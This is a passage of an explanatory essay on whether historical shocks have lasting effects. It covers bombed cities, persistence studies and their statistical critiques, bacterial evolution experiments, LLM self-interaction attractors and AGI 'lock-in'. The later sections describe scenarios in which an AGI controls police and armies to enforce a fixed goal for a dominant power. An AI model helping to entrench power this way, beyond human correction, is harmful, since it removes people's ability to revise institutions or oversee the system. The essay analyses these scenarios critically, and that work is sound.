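Another possible explanation is that people went home. In the 144 cities with casualties, the bombs killed about 1 per cent of the population on average, and most of the remaining population loss came from people leaving because their houses had burned down. Hiroshima and Nagasaki are harder to explain this way, because the atomic bombs immediately killed 20.8 per cent of Hiroshima's population and 8.5 per cent of Nagasaki's, figures that Davis and Weinstein consider too low. Both cities still returned to their pre-war growth trends, even though many Japanese feared radiation and survivors could have moved to nearby cities of similar size. Hiroshima took a little longer to recover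 than most cities.

In a later paper, *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*, Davis and Weinstein (2008) looked for signs that the bombing had pushed some Japanese cities from one stable state to another. Japanese manufacturing output fell by almost 90 per cent between 1941 and 1946, and the damage varied greatly between industries in the same city. Nagoya was hit by a greater weight of bombs than any other city, and its machinery output fell by more than 35 per cent relative to the national industry, while its ceramics output rose by 21 per cent. If each industry in each city has only one stable size, postwar growth should reverse the wartime changes. If an industry has several stable sizes, losing more than some critical amount should leave it at a lower one.

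Davis and Weinstein used data on eight industries in 114 cities and found no support for multiple stable states. Cities tended to recover both their old industries and their old share of manufacturing. Manufacturing as a whole regained its pre-war peak in the early 1960s, but its pre-war trend only near the end of that decade. Davis and Weinstein measured recovery up to the later date and report that using an earlier date would not change their main results.

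The result for industries is more surprising than the result for cities. Geography may make Tokyo, on a wide plain, larger than Kyoto, in a valley, but it hardly determines which of them makes metal goods. Even so, the test had to assume that the same percentage loss would push any city, or any industry, into a different stable state. It also could not detect a second stable state if no shock was large enough to reach it, so recovery from a large shock is consistent with either one stable state or several.

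### Bombed districts in Vietnam

Miguel and Roland (2006), in *The Long Run Impact of Bombing Vietnam*, compared 584 districts that American aircraft had bombed to very different degrees. A simple comparison could mislead, because commanders might have chosen targets that were already poorer or richer. Miguel and Roland therefore also used each district's distance from the 17th parallel, the wartime border between North and South, to predict how heavily it was bombed. This works only if distance from the old border has no other effect on a district's present prosperity, after accounting for its geography and earlier population.

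Miguel and Roland found no robust harm to consumption, literacy, infrastructure or population density up to 2002, and no robust increase in poverty. Because they compared districts with each other, their results cannot show whether the war left the whole country poorer. If every district had permanently lost a tenth of its income, the comparison would not have detected it. They conclude that local recovery can be rapid "under certain conditions" and that other settings need more study.

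### Towns that outlived their original purpose

Boats travelling up rivers in the south-eastern United States had to stop at the fall line, the last rapids before the sea. Carriers hauled the goods overland around the falls, a practice called portage, and towns such as Richmond, Virginia, grew up there. The falls also powered early mills. Railways and other sources of power later made both advantages obsolete, but Bleakley and Lin's *Portage and Path Dependence* (2012) found that the old portage sites still affect where economic activity takes place. Their 2010 working paper, *Portage*, reported that the sites had become more important over time.

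This looks like the two-ports model, with the rapids giving one place a small early lead over its neighbours. The buildings, roads and wharves that people had already paid for could also explain the effect, but an effect that depended on them alone should weaken as they wear out. If the sites instead became more important, the advantages of being near other people are the better explanation.

A large enough shock can break such a pattern. In *Resetting the Urban Network* (2018), the economists Guy Michaels and Ferdinand Rauch compared the Roman town networks of Britain and France after the fall of the western Roman Empire. Urban life collapsed almost completely in Britain, while many towns in France survived in reduced form. When towns grew again in the Middle Ages, those in France were much more likely than those in Britain to stand on Roman sites, and the difference remains today. British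 towns could move to places with access to the coast or to navigable rivers, which mattered a great deal when water was the cheapest way to carry goods. Many French towns stayed on Roman sites that lacked such access.

The locations of French towns still depend on decisions that Roman builders made almost two thousand years ago. In Britain, the collapse erased much of the influence of similar decisions. But the collapse also had lasting effects, since it led to British towns being in different places than they would have been otherwise. Two countries are a small sample, and Britain and France differed in many other ways.

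### The slave trade and the plough

Other researchers have found lasting effects in incomes and attitudes. Nathan Nunn estimated how many people the slave trades took from each of 52 African countries between 1400 and 1900 in *The Long-term Effects of Africa's Slave Trades* (2008), using shipping records and documents on the ethnic origins of enslaved people. The countries that lost the most people for their size had lower average incomes in 2000. To check that slave traders had not taken more people from places that were already poor, he used each country's distance from the markets where buyers wanted slaves. He and Leonard Wantchekon later found that people from the ethnic groups the trade had hit hardest are less trusting today.

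In *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013), Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nunn tested the old idea that farming with ploughs led people to see the home as the place for women. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than hoeing, so it may have given men the main role in the fields. They found that fewer women now do paid work in countries where people's ancestors used ploughs. A similar pattern appeared among children of immigrants who grew up in the same country but whose parents came from many different ones. If the effect is real, people carried it with them when they moved, unlike the effect of a portage site.

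### The dispute over spatial noise

The economist Morgan Kelly argues that many such findings may be accidents of geography. Neighbouring places resemble one another, and many things vary gradually across a continent, so two unrelated maps that both change smoothly from north to south will often seem to match. Standard tests can count a hundred similar neighbours as a hundred separate pieces of evidence. Kelly examined 27 published studies for this problem in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, a 2019 working paper. *Understanding Persistence*, a year later, re-examined 25 studies and found that simple allowances for spatial trends typically cut the estimated effect by more than half.

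Conley and Kelly (2024), in a later version of *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, demonstrate the problem with 250 imaginary towns scattered over a square. Each town has a "historical" value and a "modern" value. The two are unrelated, but nearby towns have similar values of each. A sound test would give a significant result in about 5 per cent of such simulations. A standard test gave one in 38 per cent, and in 8 per cent the link looked strong enough to convince almost any economist. Because nearby towns are similar, the 250 towns provided about as much information for estimating an average as 12 unrelated towns would.

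They then retested 30 studies from leading journals. They removed broad geographical patterns by fitting a smooth surface over the map. In most cases they also grouped the places into a few large regions, usually four, and counted only the regions as separate pieces of evidence. The table shows the results for the three studies of the slave trade and the plough. Each figure is the probability of finding a link at least as strong as the one observed if no link really existed.

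| Claimed effect | Original method | With simple geographical trends | With Conley and Kelly's full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slave trade on income | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Slave trade on trust | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.58 |
| Plough on women's work | under 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.28 |

Only 2 of the 30 studies remained significant at the 5 per cent level, and 3 more had p-values between 0.07 and 0.09. In two-thirds of the studies, the effect ran in the opposite direction in at least one of the large regions. Some of the changes in the table have other causes, because Conley and Kelly also added malaria prevalence to the slave-trade regression and dropped Iceland and Djibouti from the plough study.

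These results do not rule out the effects, because with so few independent regions even a large effect may be impossible to distinguish from noise. Conley and Kelly say that we cannot tell from the available data whether the effects exist. They retested one main regression from each study and did not judge the studies' other evidence, such as evidence from the children of immigrants. That evidence partly has the same problem, because the parents' countries of origin are also neighbours.

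The main reply is Voth's *Persistence* (2020), which questions whether the criticisms are valid. Voth accepts that misattribution and selective reporting are common in the field but concludes that persistence is real, and he wants researchers to study its mechanisms and when it breaks down. He also co-wrote one of the 30 studies, which links medieval massacres of Jews to support for the Nazis in the same German towns. In the retest, its p-value rose from 0.012 to 0.07.

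Since then the two sides have moved closer on method. Müller and Watson (2024), in *Spatial Unit Roots and Spurious Regression*, showed that when places depend strongly on their neighbours, false findings can appear even with the usual corrections, and provided tests for such cases. Conley and Kelly's paper came out in the *Journal of International Economics* in 2025. Becker, Boll and Voth (2026), in *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis*, released software for applying Müller and Watson's methods, so a leading defender of persistence now helps other researchers check for the problem. Researchers still need to decide how far apart two places must be to count as separate evidence, which is the subject of *Bandwidth Selection for Spatial HAC Standard Errors* (2026). They have not settled how many of the well-known findings are true.

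The 30 studies do not include the work on portage sites, Roman towns or bombing. But a similar worry applies to findings that effects fade. Japan's northern cities, for example, all escaped heavy bombing for the same reason. If neighbouring cities shared the same fate in this way, the true margin of error around "no lasting effect" is wider than the published one. The criticism therefore weakens claims that effects last, but adds little support to claims that they fade.

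### Evolution run more than once

Unlike historians, biologists can restart events from the same point, by freezing bacteria and reviving them later. Michael Travisano, Judith Mongold, Albert Bennett and Richard Lenski used this method in an experiment reported in 1995. They took a founder from each of 12 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that had spent 2,000 generations living on glucose. They started three new populations from each founder and kept all 36 on another sugar, maltose, for 1,000 generations.

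This design separates the effects of history from those of chance. Populations with the same founder start out identical and live in identical conditions, so any differences that arise between them are due to chance. If populations with one founder differ on average from those with another, their earlier history still matters.

At first the founders differed a great deal in fitness on maltose, meaning how fast they multiplied in competition with a standard strain. After 1,000 generations those differences had largely disappeared, because the populations that started with the lowest fitness gained the most. The founders' histories had also left them with different cell sizes, and much of that difference remained. Size was only weakly connected with fitness in this environment, so natural selection did little to make the populations converge in size.

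In 2008, Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski reported an experiment on a change that came much later. Lenski had started 12 identical populations in 1988, in a broth that contains citrate as well as glucose. *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present, and for more than 30,000 generations none of the populations did. By generation 31,500 one population could, and it grew much larger as a result.

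This might have been a single, extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time in any of the populations, or earlier mutations might have made it more likely. To find out, the team restarted evolution from samples of the successful population frozen at different generations. The ability did not evolve in 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor or in 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples gained it significantly more often. Some change by generation 20,000 had made the ability more likely to evolve, more than 10,000 generations before anyone could see a difference.

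Measuring citrate use at generation 25,000 would have shown no difference among the 12 populations, although one was already closer to evolving it. The lack of a visible difference is therefore poor evidence that an early event has stopped mattering. But a population may not need a rare history to evolve citrate use. In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich reported that *E. coli* could evolve it within about 100 generations under conditions that strongly favoured it. How long a population's history matters thus depends on its environment as well as its genes.

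### What separates the effects that lasted

Differences faded where something acted directly on the quantity researchers measured. Natural selection acted on fitness, and in a bombed city, empty land, cheap sites and unfilled jobs plausibly attracted people and firms. Cell size was under much weaker pressure, so old differences remained. The same may be true of habits that parents pass to their children, if the findings on trust and the plough are correct.

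In the towns, the pressure was strong, but it favored whichever site was already ahead. Merchants at a portage site would have lost money by moving alone to a better place, and so would the inhabitants of a French town far from any navigable river. Only an event that moved nearly everyone at once could relocate a town, so the first choice of site lasted.

Geography, by contrast, can produce the same outcome again without depending on past events. Davis and Weinstein used archaeological sites and old censuses to compare the population density of 39 Japanese regions over 8,000 years. On a scale where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relation, the ranking of the regions in 1998 has a correlation of 0.31 with their ranking in hunter-gatherer times, 0.71 with the year 725 and 0.83 with 1600. The total population grew almost a thousandfold over the 8,000 years. Plains, rivers and coasts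 change slowly and have favoured some regions throughout.

Geography cannot be the whole explanation. The share of the population living in the five largest regions rose from 18 per cent in 1872 to 41 per cent in 1998, as Japan industrialised and people gained more from living close together. The two causes are hard to tell apart in a city that has both a good harbour and a million people. Such a city might recover from a bombing because of the harbour, or because everyone expects everyone else to come back. Davis and Weinstein note that they could not observe these expectations. The difference matters to a planner because a loss of confidence could empty a city held together by expectations, but it would not take away the advantages of a harbour.

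These studies also give little idea of how often ordinary events have lasting effects, because researchers choose famous disasters and institutions, and journals may prefer striking results. Thorstad regards the findings on persistence as mostly negative, and adds that the supposed exceptions usually had short-term effects of comparable importance. The slave trade, for example, killed or enslaved millions of people. But a study can only find effects on what it measures. The atomic bombs' effect on the size of Hiroshima and Nagasaki faded, but the deaths were permanent, and Thorstad himself points out that the bombs ended a major war.

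### Recovery depends on the surrounding world

Government reconstruction grants explain very little of the recovery of Japanese cities, though this does not mean that cities recover by themselves. In Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the grants account for less than one percentage point of growth between 1947 and 1960, when total growth ranged from 55 to 96 per cent. The four cities that received the most per head were small northern cities that the Americans had never targeted.

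But much of what a city needs had survived. Davis and Weinstein report that between 1935 and 1945 Japan lost 81 per cent of its ships and 34 per cent of its industrial machinery, but only 7 per cent of its railways and 11 per cent of its power stations. Trains through Hiroshima were delayed by only a few hours. Unbombed cities held 37 per cent of the urban population, and some 6.6 million soldiers and civilians came home from overseas. The country still functioned, so survivors and newcomers could buy food, hire builders and sell goods.

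Factories also depended on one another. Between October 1944 and July 1945, output fell by almost three-quarters in factories that were hit, by just over half in undamaged factories in bombed cities, and by a quarter in cities that were not bombed. Many of the undamaged factories in bombed cities had lost their suppliers. A factory's recovery presumably depended on its suppliers' recovery as well as on its own repairs.

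Whether an effect fades can depend on the surroundings. According to Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, the economists Steven Brakman, Harry Garretsen and Marc Schramm found that bombed cities in West Germany recovered much as the Japanese ones did, while those in East Germany did not follow this pattern. The two halves had been one country before the war but had different economic systems after it. In Roman Britain, the state and the trade that had supported the towns disappeared along with them, and many of the old sites never recovered. In the laboratory, selection evened out the differences in fitness only because someone kept moving the bacteria into fresh broth of the same kind.

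A goal's footprint, the part of the world it depends on, therefore includes whatever restores the outcome after a disturbance. If the goal in 1945 had been for Hiroshima to have its expected population in 1965, success would have depended little on exactly how many buildings the bomb destroyed, but it would have depended on whether Japan still had railways, farms, a working government and people willing to move there. A planner could have left all of these to other people, but it could have ignored most of the damage only as long as these conditions held.

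For the same reason, evidence about local shocks may not apply to a shock that strikes everywhere. The city in the council's example could draw people and materials from elsewhere after a flood, but it might have no intact neighbour to draw on after a pandemic or a war that damaged every city in the region. Comparisons between bombed and unbombed places cannot measure recovery from such a shock, because they require some places that escaped damage.

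### Decades, centuries and longer periods

The studies of bombing cover about 20 to 30 years. If 90 per cent of a shock faded quickly and 10 per cent were permanent, the Japanese estimates would be too imprecise to detect the permanent part, but after 500 years it would be the only part left. Davis and Weinstein acknowledge that a small permanent component would be very hard to rule out. They argue that, if it is as small as their results suggest, it might take thousands of years to shape the pattern of city sizes. That makes it unimportant for most economic questions but possibly decisive for a goal with a very long horizon.

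A long record of persistence is also limited evidence that an effect will continue. Suppose the French pattern of town sites has lasted 1,500 years and faces a constant risk of an event that breaks it. If such events come once every 500 years on average, the pattern had about a 5 per cent chance of lasting this long, so the record is consistent with a rate only somewhat lower than that. At one event every 500 years, the pattern would have only a 37 per cent chance of surviving the next 500. Researchers also chose to study Roman towns partly because so many still exist, which makes the record a biased guide to the risk.

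## Whether advanced AI would make effects last

The Roman town sites in France lasted because nothing ever moved all the townspeople at once, but no Roman builder could have prevented such an event. Some writers think advanced AI would let people prevent disruptions of this kind, so that arrangements made this century could last for millions of years. Nobody can test that yet, but researchers can run current AI systems for many rounds and measure how much the starting conditions still matter at the end.

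### Models that rewrite their own text

A large language model is a program trained on a vast amount of writing to respond to text with text. Feeding each output back in as the next input creates a chain like the game of telephone. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) built such chains with six models. Each chain started from one of 20 human-written texts and ran for 50 steps. At every step, a fresh copy of the model saw only the latest text and one of three instructions: rephrase it without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it to write something new, or continue it. The team ran each combination of model, starting text and instruction five times, producing 1,800 chains. They measured each text's length, difficulty, positivity and toxicity (how rude or disrespectful it was).

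To find out how much the starting text still mattered, they fitted a straight line for each measure:

final value = I + s × initial value

The share of an initial difference that remains, on average, after 50 steps is s. If s is 0.2, two starting texts that differ in length by 1,000 characters lead to final texts that differ by 200 on average, and another 50 steps would reduce this to 40. Repeating the calculation indefinitely leads to the value I/(1 − s), which Perez and colleagues treat as the position of an attractor. They call 1 − s its strength. The same formula applies to the city whose population closed a tenth of its gap every year, but here each repetition is 50 steps instead of a year.

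The calculation converged for every combination of model, instruction and measure, but the attractors differed in strength. They were strongest when the models had to continue the text and weakest when they had to rephrase it. A likely reason is that a continuation need not repeat anything from the text before it, so the next copy of the model may be given no text about the chain's original subject. Toxicity quickly fell to almost nothing. With rephrasing, the texts' positivity was spread much as it had been at the start.

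Fitting a single straight line can also mislead. In chains of two Llama models, the positivity of the texts settled into two clusters, so the calculated position of the attractor could fall between them, where there were few texts.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase a text 15 times in a row. The wording tended to settle into a two-step cycle, with each version resembling the one two steps earlier. One sentence alternated between calling the filibuster a safeguard and calling it a protection. On a scale where 1 means that every version exactly repeats the one two steps earlier, six of the models scored between 0.60 and 0.86 in English. The cycle persisted when the team varied the instructions or alternated between four different models.

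The starting text still mattered a great deal in this experiment, because a sentence about the filibuster stayed about the filibuster. In effect, each meaning had its own small attractor. Most of the information loss also seems to have come early. At first it was hard to reconstruct a version from the one after it, but within a few rounds this became nearly as easy as predicting the next version. Information that survived those rounds was therefore likely to last, as in Wentworth's Telephone Theorem.

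### Models that talk to each other

The best-known example comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In its system card of May 2025, a report on tests of two new models, Anthropic described conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 that were given almost no instructions except that they could do as they pleased. In 90 to 100 per cent of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or empty messages. In a set of 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared in every one, about 96 times on average. Anthropic called this pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor and reported that it had not trained the model to behave this way.

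The researcher who set up these conversations recalls in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that they all followed a very similar pattern, though they differed in flavour and in exactly where they ended. But the pattern depended on the set-up. When the copies could end the conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns, usually before the spiritual stage. When the model had a specific task or role, it reached that stage within 50 turns in only about 13 per cent of cases.

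The pattern also depended on the model. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarises a later test of seven Claude models, with 200 conversations for each. Consciousness was the most common main topic for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72 per cent of conversations) and Opus 4 (about 35 per cent). For Haiku 4.5 it was the conversation itself (about 50 per cent), and for Opus 4.6 it was "performativity" (about 46 per cent). The figure for Opus 4 is probably lower than in the earlier report because the later test counted only the main topic of each conversation.

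Conversations between different models can also get stuck in repetition. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) describes 50 conversations, each started from a different sentence. In 35 of them, the models began repeating each other's messages within 25 turns.

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, set up 20-turn debates between language models on 20 controversial topics. They converted each message into 384 numbers that represent its content and style, then subtracted the average for its topic. When a model debated a copy of itself, its last messages tended to fall in a region typical of that model. Repeated runs with different random choices ended in similar regions. Because the subtraction had already removed most of the topic's effect, these results don't show that the topic had stopped mattering.

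Ko and Geiping's measure of how far apart these regions lie is weaker evidence than it seems. It divides the average squared distance between two models' end points by the spread of one model's end points, and they treat any value above 1 as a sign of separation. But the squared distance includes the spread of both models' end points, so the value can never be below 1. Two models whose end points had the same spread and overlapped completely would score 2, and four of the eight models in their table score below 2.

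When two different models debated each other, their last messages were on average 23.6 per cent closer together than when each debated a copy of itself. Convergence ranged from zero to 68 per cent, and one model often influenced the other more. On a scale from 0 (the model ended where it would have with its own copy) to 1 (it ended where its partner would have), Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67.

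These experiments are weak evidence about societies. The conversations were closed off from the world, so no new fact, rival or emergency could interrupt them, and the models had nothing to gain or lose. Researchers also stopped the experiments after 15 to 50 steps, too few to show whether the end points would last. In a society, people constantly bring in new information and new aims, as the tasks did in Anthropic's 13 per cent result.

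The experiments show how a small bias can decide an outcome if the same system applies it repeatedly. If a government used copies of one model for most of its work, this might happen in thousands of offices at once. But the model can also change, though slowly, and Anthropic's later models had different favourite topics. Whether such an effect lasted would therefore depend on who could replace the model.

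### How a goal could be kept from drifting

The argument that AI could make effects last relies on a different property of these systems, which is that people can copy them exactly. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed statements of many different values or goals perfectly, far into the future. They also argue that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that would very probably pursue those goals competently for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

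They define a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards, in that far fewer possibilities still have a non-trivial probability. The feature does not have to stay constant. If an event ensured that a country would always alternate between booms and slumps, that pattern would be locked in even though the economy kept changing. Global value lock-in happens when all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than was possible before, and are very unlikely to adopt others.

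Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes how advanced AI could make effects last. Suppose one power dominates the world and wants to enforce a constitution for ever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to aim to enforce it, then gives the AGI control of the police and the army, or makes every military and police robot obey the constitution. It stores copies of the AGI in many places. As the working systems learn and change, it reloads the original from time to time to check that they still have the same goal. MacAskill compares this to asking two of the people who wrote the American constitution what they meant, instead of relying on the Supreme Court to interpret it.

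Storing several copies protects the goal because the keepers can compare them and repair any that have changed. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupted each year, and the keepers restore every copy to the majority version once a year. A single copy has a 0.7 per cent chance of surviving 500 years intact. With three copies, the original version has about an 86 per cent chance of surviving the same period. With 11, the chance of losing it is about 1 in 2,300 over a million years. With 21, it is about 1 in 30,000 over a trillion years.

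This is a restoring force on the goal itself, because a keeper with the original can undo any number of small changes. In the chains of paraphrases, each copy of the model saw only the previous version of the text, so it could not restore what earlier steps had lost.

The figures assume that the copies fail independently. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a war or software flaw that corrupts all the copies together, the goal lasts 10,000 years on average, however many copies there are. Repair also preserves any mistake in the original, so if training gives the AGI a slightly different goal from the one its makers intended, the keepers will restore the wrong goal.

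### What has ended past arrangements

MacAskill wants to show that some events this century could have effects that meet three conditions. The effects must be path-dependent, meaning they could easily have been absent if history had gone differently. They must be extremely persistent, lasting in expectation for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime. And they must predictably change the expected value of the future. The last condition matters for someone deciding what to do, but an event can be part of a goal's footprint without meeting it.

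He accepts that civilisation has always been in flux, but thinks this is poor evidence about the future. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, yet always ends up in one slot. He argues that much of the flux so far had particular causes, which new technology could remove.

| What has ended past arrangements | What might prevent it |
|---|---|
| Later officials reinterpret the founders' rules | An AGI with the rules as its fixed goal |
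| Rulers die | Digital minds, or medicine that stops ageing |
| Children grow up with different values from their parents | The ability to choose the values of new minds |
| People change their own minds | The ability to fix one's own beliefs |
| Inventions upset the balance of power | A point at which nearly everything has been discovered |
| Rivals compete or invade | One dominant power, or technology that strongly favours defenders |
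| Leaders make mistakes, and disasters surprise them | Much better forecasts |

Some of these changes could happen without a dictator. Parents who could choose their children's moral views might choose the views of their own time, which could end the moral progress that comes from each generation starting afresh. A dictator who could design the population would need hardly any police, because nobody would want to rebel.

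MacAskill also discusses what would happen if people settled other star systems. If each system were much easier to defend than to attack, whoever held it first could keep it indefinitely. The final distribution of power would then depend heavily on the rule for dividing up the systems, whether by first arrival, by auction or by some other agreed procedure.

He thinks human extinction is less special than many people assume. If humans died out but most other mammals did not, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. If both chances were exactly a half, extinction would leave the region empty a quarter of the time and change who lives there the other three-quarters. Preventing extinction therefore raises the same question as his other examples,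 namely whether one civilisation would be better than another.

### Holding power long enough to keep it

A government may be able to gain permanent control even if it lacks the means to do so at first. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can make it very likely that they will stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to secure the next 20 years, then use those 20 to secure 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

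It would be a large change from ordinary politics. A government with a 10 per cent chance of losing power every decade has about a 1 in 40,000 chance of lasting 1,000 years. If the risk is instead 10 per cent in each of MacAskill's terms, and each term is twice as long as the last, the government has about a 48 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years and about a 17 per cent chance of lasting a million years. It will still almost certainly lose power eventually. If the risk also halves with each new term, starting from 10 per cent, the government has about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power.

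Whether power can last for ever therefore depends on how fast the risk of losing it falls from one term to the next, and nobody has data on that. MacAskill gives reasons why leaders might try to make it last. Rulers throughout history have purged their opponents, and those who expected to live indefinitely would gain even more from staying in power. Rapid progress in AI could also turn a country's small lead into a decisive one, and create dangers that give its leaders a reason to introduce mass surveillance.

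Overall, he estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than the risk of extinction or an AI takeover. If the future's value depended on three independent and equally important coin tosses, this would be like learning the result of one. The standard deviation would fall by only about 18 per cent, since the square root of two-thirds is about 0.82, so most of the uncertainty would remain in 2100. The estimate is a personal judgement, not derived from a model.

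### Whether civilisation has to settle down

The roulette ball has to stop because friction takes away its energy. It is less clear that civilisation has to. A rough model might describe the world at time t with three quantities. One is a list p of the shares of power that different value systems hold, which add up to 1. Another is the degree of cooperation between them, c, which runs from 0 for pure self-interest to 1 for a perfect compromise. The last is the level of technology, a, which runs from 0 for none to 1 for everything physically possible. If s(t) stands for all three together, and f gives the change from one period to the next, then

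s(t + 1) = s(t) + f(s(t))

Civilisation stays in the same state where f is zero. In such a state, one value system might hold all the power, in which case c no longer matters, or several might share power permanently, with or without much cooperation. Technology could stop at any level, and a = 0 means that civilisation has ended. Each of these states might be an attractor, but under f the world could also repeat a cycle for ever or follow an irregular path like those in Lorenz's model.

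The main reason to expect civilisation to settle is that it would only have to enter a state with no exit once to stay there permanently. If the chance of entering such a state is 1 per cent per century, the chance of entering one within 10,000 years is about 63 per cent, and within 100,000 years more than 99.99 per cent.

But this requires such a state to exist and to remain within reach. Life on Earth has evolved for billions of years without settling into a fixed set of species, although some species have barely changed for very long periods. Change might also keep slowing down without ever stopping. If its rate is inversely proportional to the time elapsed, as much change happens between years 1,000 and 10,000 as between years 100 and 1,000. Some quantities might also settle while others keep changing. For example, technology could reach its limit while values continue to go in and out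 of fashion.

A state's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which civilisation would move towards that state. Saying that many starting points lead to a state is a claim about histories that never happened. Civilisation has only one actual starting point, and it may lie outside every basin.

Even if the world never settled, an action now could have lasting effects, but it would be harder to predict whether they were good.

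### Copying errors, competition and surprises

Few writers treat the case for lock-in as settled. Holden Karnofsky argued in a series of posts that this could be the most important century in history, partly because AI might lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. He later listed lock-in among the weakest points of his argument in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". The blog *Overcoming Bias* had already criticised him on this point.

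Exact copying deals with much of the common worry that aims will change as people or machines pass them on, but a perfectly copied goal still has to be applied to new situations. A constitution from this century might give every person a vote, and its keepers might later have to decide whether a million copies of one digital mind are a million people. MacAskill suggests asking the original AGI. That system would know nothing of the intervening centuries, so someone would have to explain them, and its answer could depend on the explanation. If the keepers let it learn about them for itself, its goal might change in the process. Checking against the original would probably slow drift a great deal, but it is hard to see how it could rule it out. Some values also favour continued change, so their supporters would not want to fix them at all.

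Competition could also make effects fade, because a country that spends heavily on preserving its present aims could lose ground to one that adapts. MacAskill replies that competition might end, either because one power wins or because defence becomes so strong that nobody can conquer anybody else. Rival countries could also use AGI to enforce treaties that neither side could break. He acknowledges that periods when defenders had the advantage, such as the age of castles, have always ended when someone invented a better way to attack. His argument therefore requires the defenders' advantage to last until nothing important is left to invent. Nobody knows how far away that point is, or whether defenders would be ahead when it came.

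Institutions also face shocks that nobody foresees. MacAskill expects advanced AI to predict and manage almost any environmental risk, and better planning would surely prevent many of the mistakes that have brought down governments. Chaos limits what even a very intelligent planner can forecast, but an institution may not need to predict a disaster if it can recover from it. The greater danger would be an event that damaged everything recovery relied on, such as a failure in software that every police robot used.

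The technical part of the argument is stronger than the political part. Exact copying and error correction already work for ordinary computer files, and the main unsolved step is giving an AGI the intended goal. The political part requires someone to gain lasting control, want to lock in the future and avoid any fatal mistake in the early decades. Many past rulers tried this with weaker tools and failed, so there is no successful example to learn from.

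### A few contested events

If lock-in is possible, a goal about the distant future may depend mostly on a short period. Suppose that in year 30 of the council's 500-year plan, a world government adopts a permanent rule about where people may live, and AGI enforces it. One version would keep the city and another would clear the coast. The population in year 500 would then depend on which version passed and whether anything could break the enforcement. A flood in year 200 would hardly matter, because the restoring forces would still work if the rule had kept the city, and no one would be living there if it had cleared the coast.

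The goal's footprint could be very large before such an event, as with the two ports when neither has a clear lead, and quite small afterward. The choice of rule might depend on which country had the best AI that year, on a narrow vote or on an accident in the training of one system.

MacAskill suggests that some past events may already have had this kind of influence. In 1787, the founders of the United States wrote liberal values into a constitution that is still in force, in modified form. If the United States is the first to build AI far more capable than any human, and AGI then enforces institutions based on those values, the founders will have shaped the very distant future. If another country builds it first, much of their influence may fade.

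Even with lock-in, some outcomes would not depend on these contests. If a permanent constitution guaranteed free speech but did not regulate housing or migration, the city's size might still depend on rents, wages and the harbour. Lock-in may also never happen. If there is a 30 per cent chance that an early event fixes the city's fate, there is a 70 per cent chance that its population in year 500 depends mainly on slow variables and on luck in the preceding few decades. A complete list of what the goal depends on would have to cover both possibilities, so it would include this century's negotiations, even those between governments unaware of the city.

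## What a longer horizon changes for a planner

A planner with a 500-year goal may have to decide whether to accept a bad decade now for a better chance of a good outcome in an event that settles the city's fate for centuries. The usual mathematical model for such choices is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It is a Markov chain, like the port that moves at random between open and shut, with the addition of someone whose choices can change the odds of each move.

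### States, actions and rewards

Each year the planner in an MDP observes the current state and chooses an action. The state and action together determine the probabilities for next year's state. A reward is a number that measures how well the year went. For the port, the states are open and shut, the actions might be hiring dredging crews or saving the money, and the reward could be 1 for a year when the port is open and 0 for a year when it is shut. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Once the planner chooses a policy, the MDP becomes an ordinary Markov chain with a reward for each state.

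The planner also needs a way to add up rewards from different years. The textbook *Markov Decision Processes and Reinforcement Learning* (Puterman and Chan, 2026) covers totals over a fixed number of steps, discounted totals and long-run averages. A discounted total multiplies a reward t years away by γ<sup>t</sup>, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Zurek and Chen (2024) note in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs* that the first 1/(1 − γ) steps dominate such a total. If each step is a year and γ is 0.998, these are the first 500 years, which carry about 63 per cent of the weight. Moving γ closer to 1 is therefore one way to lengthen a planner's horizon.

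### The average and the head start

The gain of a policy is its average reward per year in the long run. The bias of a starting state is the total advantage or disadvantage, relative to that average, of starting there. Nazarathy (2014), in *Advanced Finite Regular Markov Chains*, a set of notes on a chapter of Martin Puterman's earlier textbook, derives two formulas that connect them. They apply to a chain that can get from every state to every other and is not locked into a fixed cycle. If g is the gain and h(s) is the bias of the starting state s, then

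total reward over T years ≈ gT + h(s)

discounted total ≈ g/(1 − γ) + h(s)

The errors shrink to zero as T grows or as γ approaches 1.

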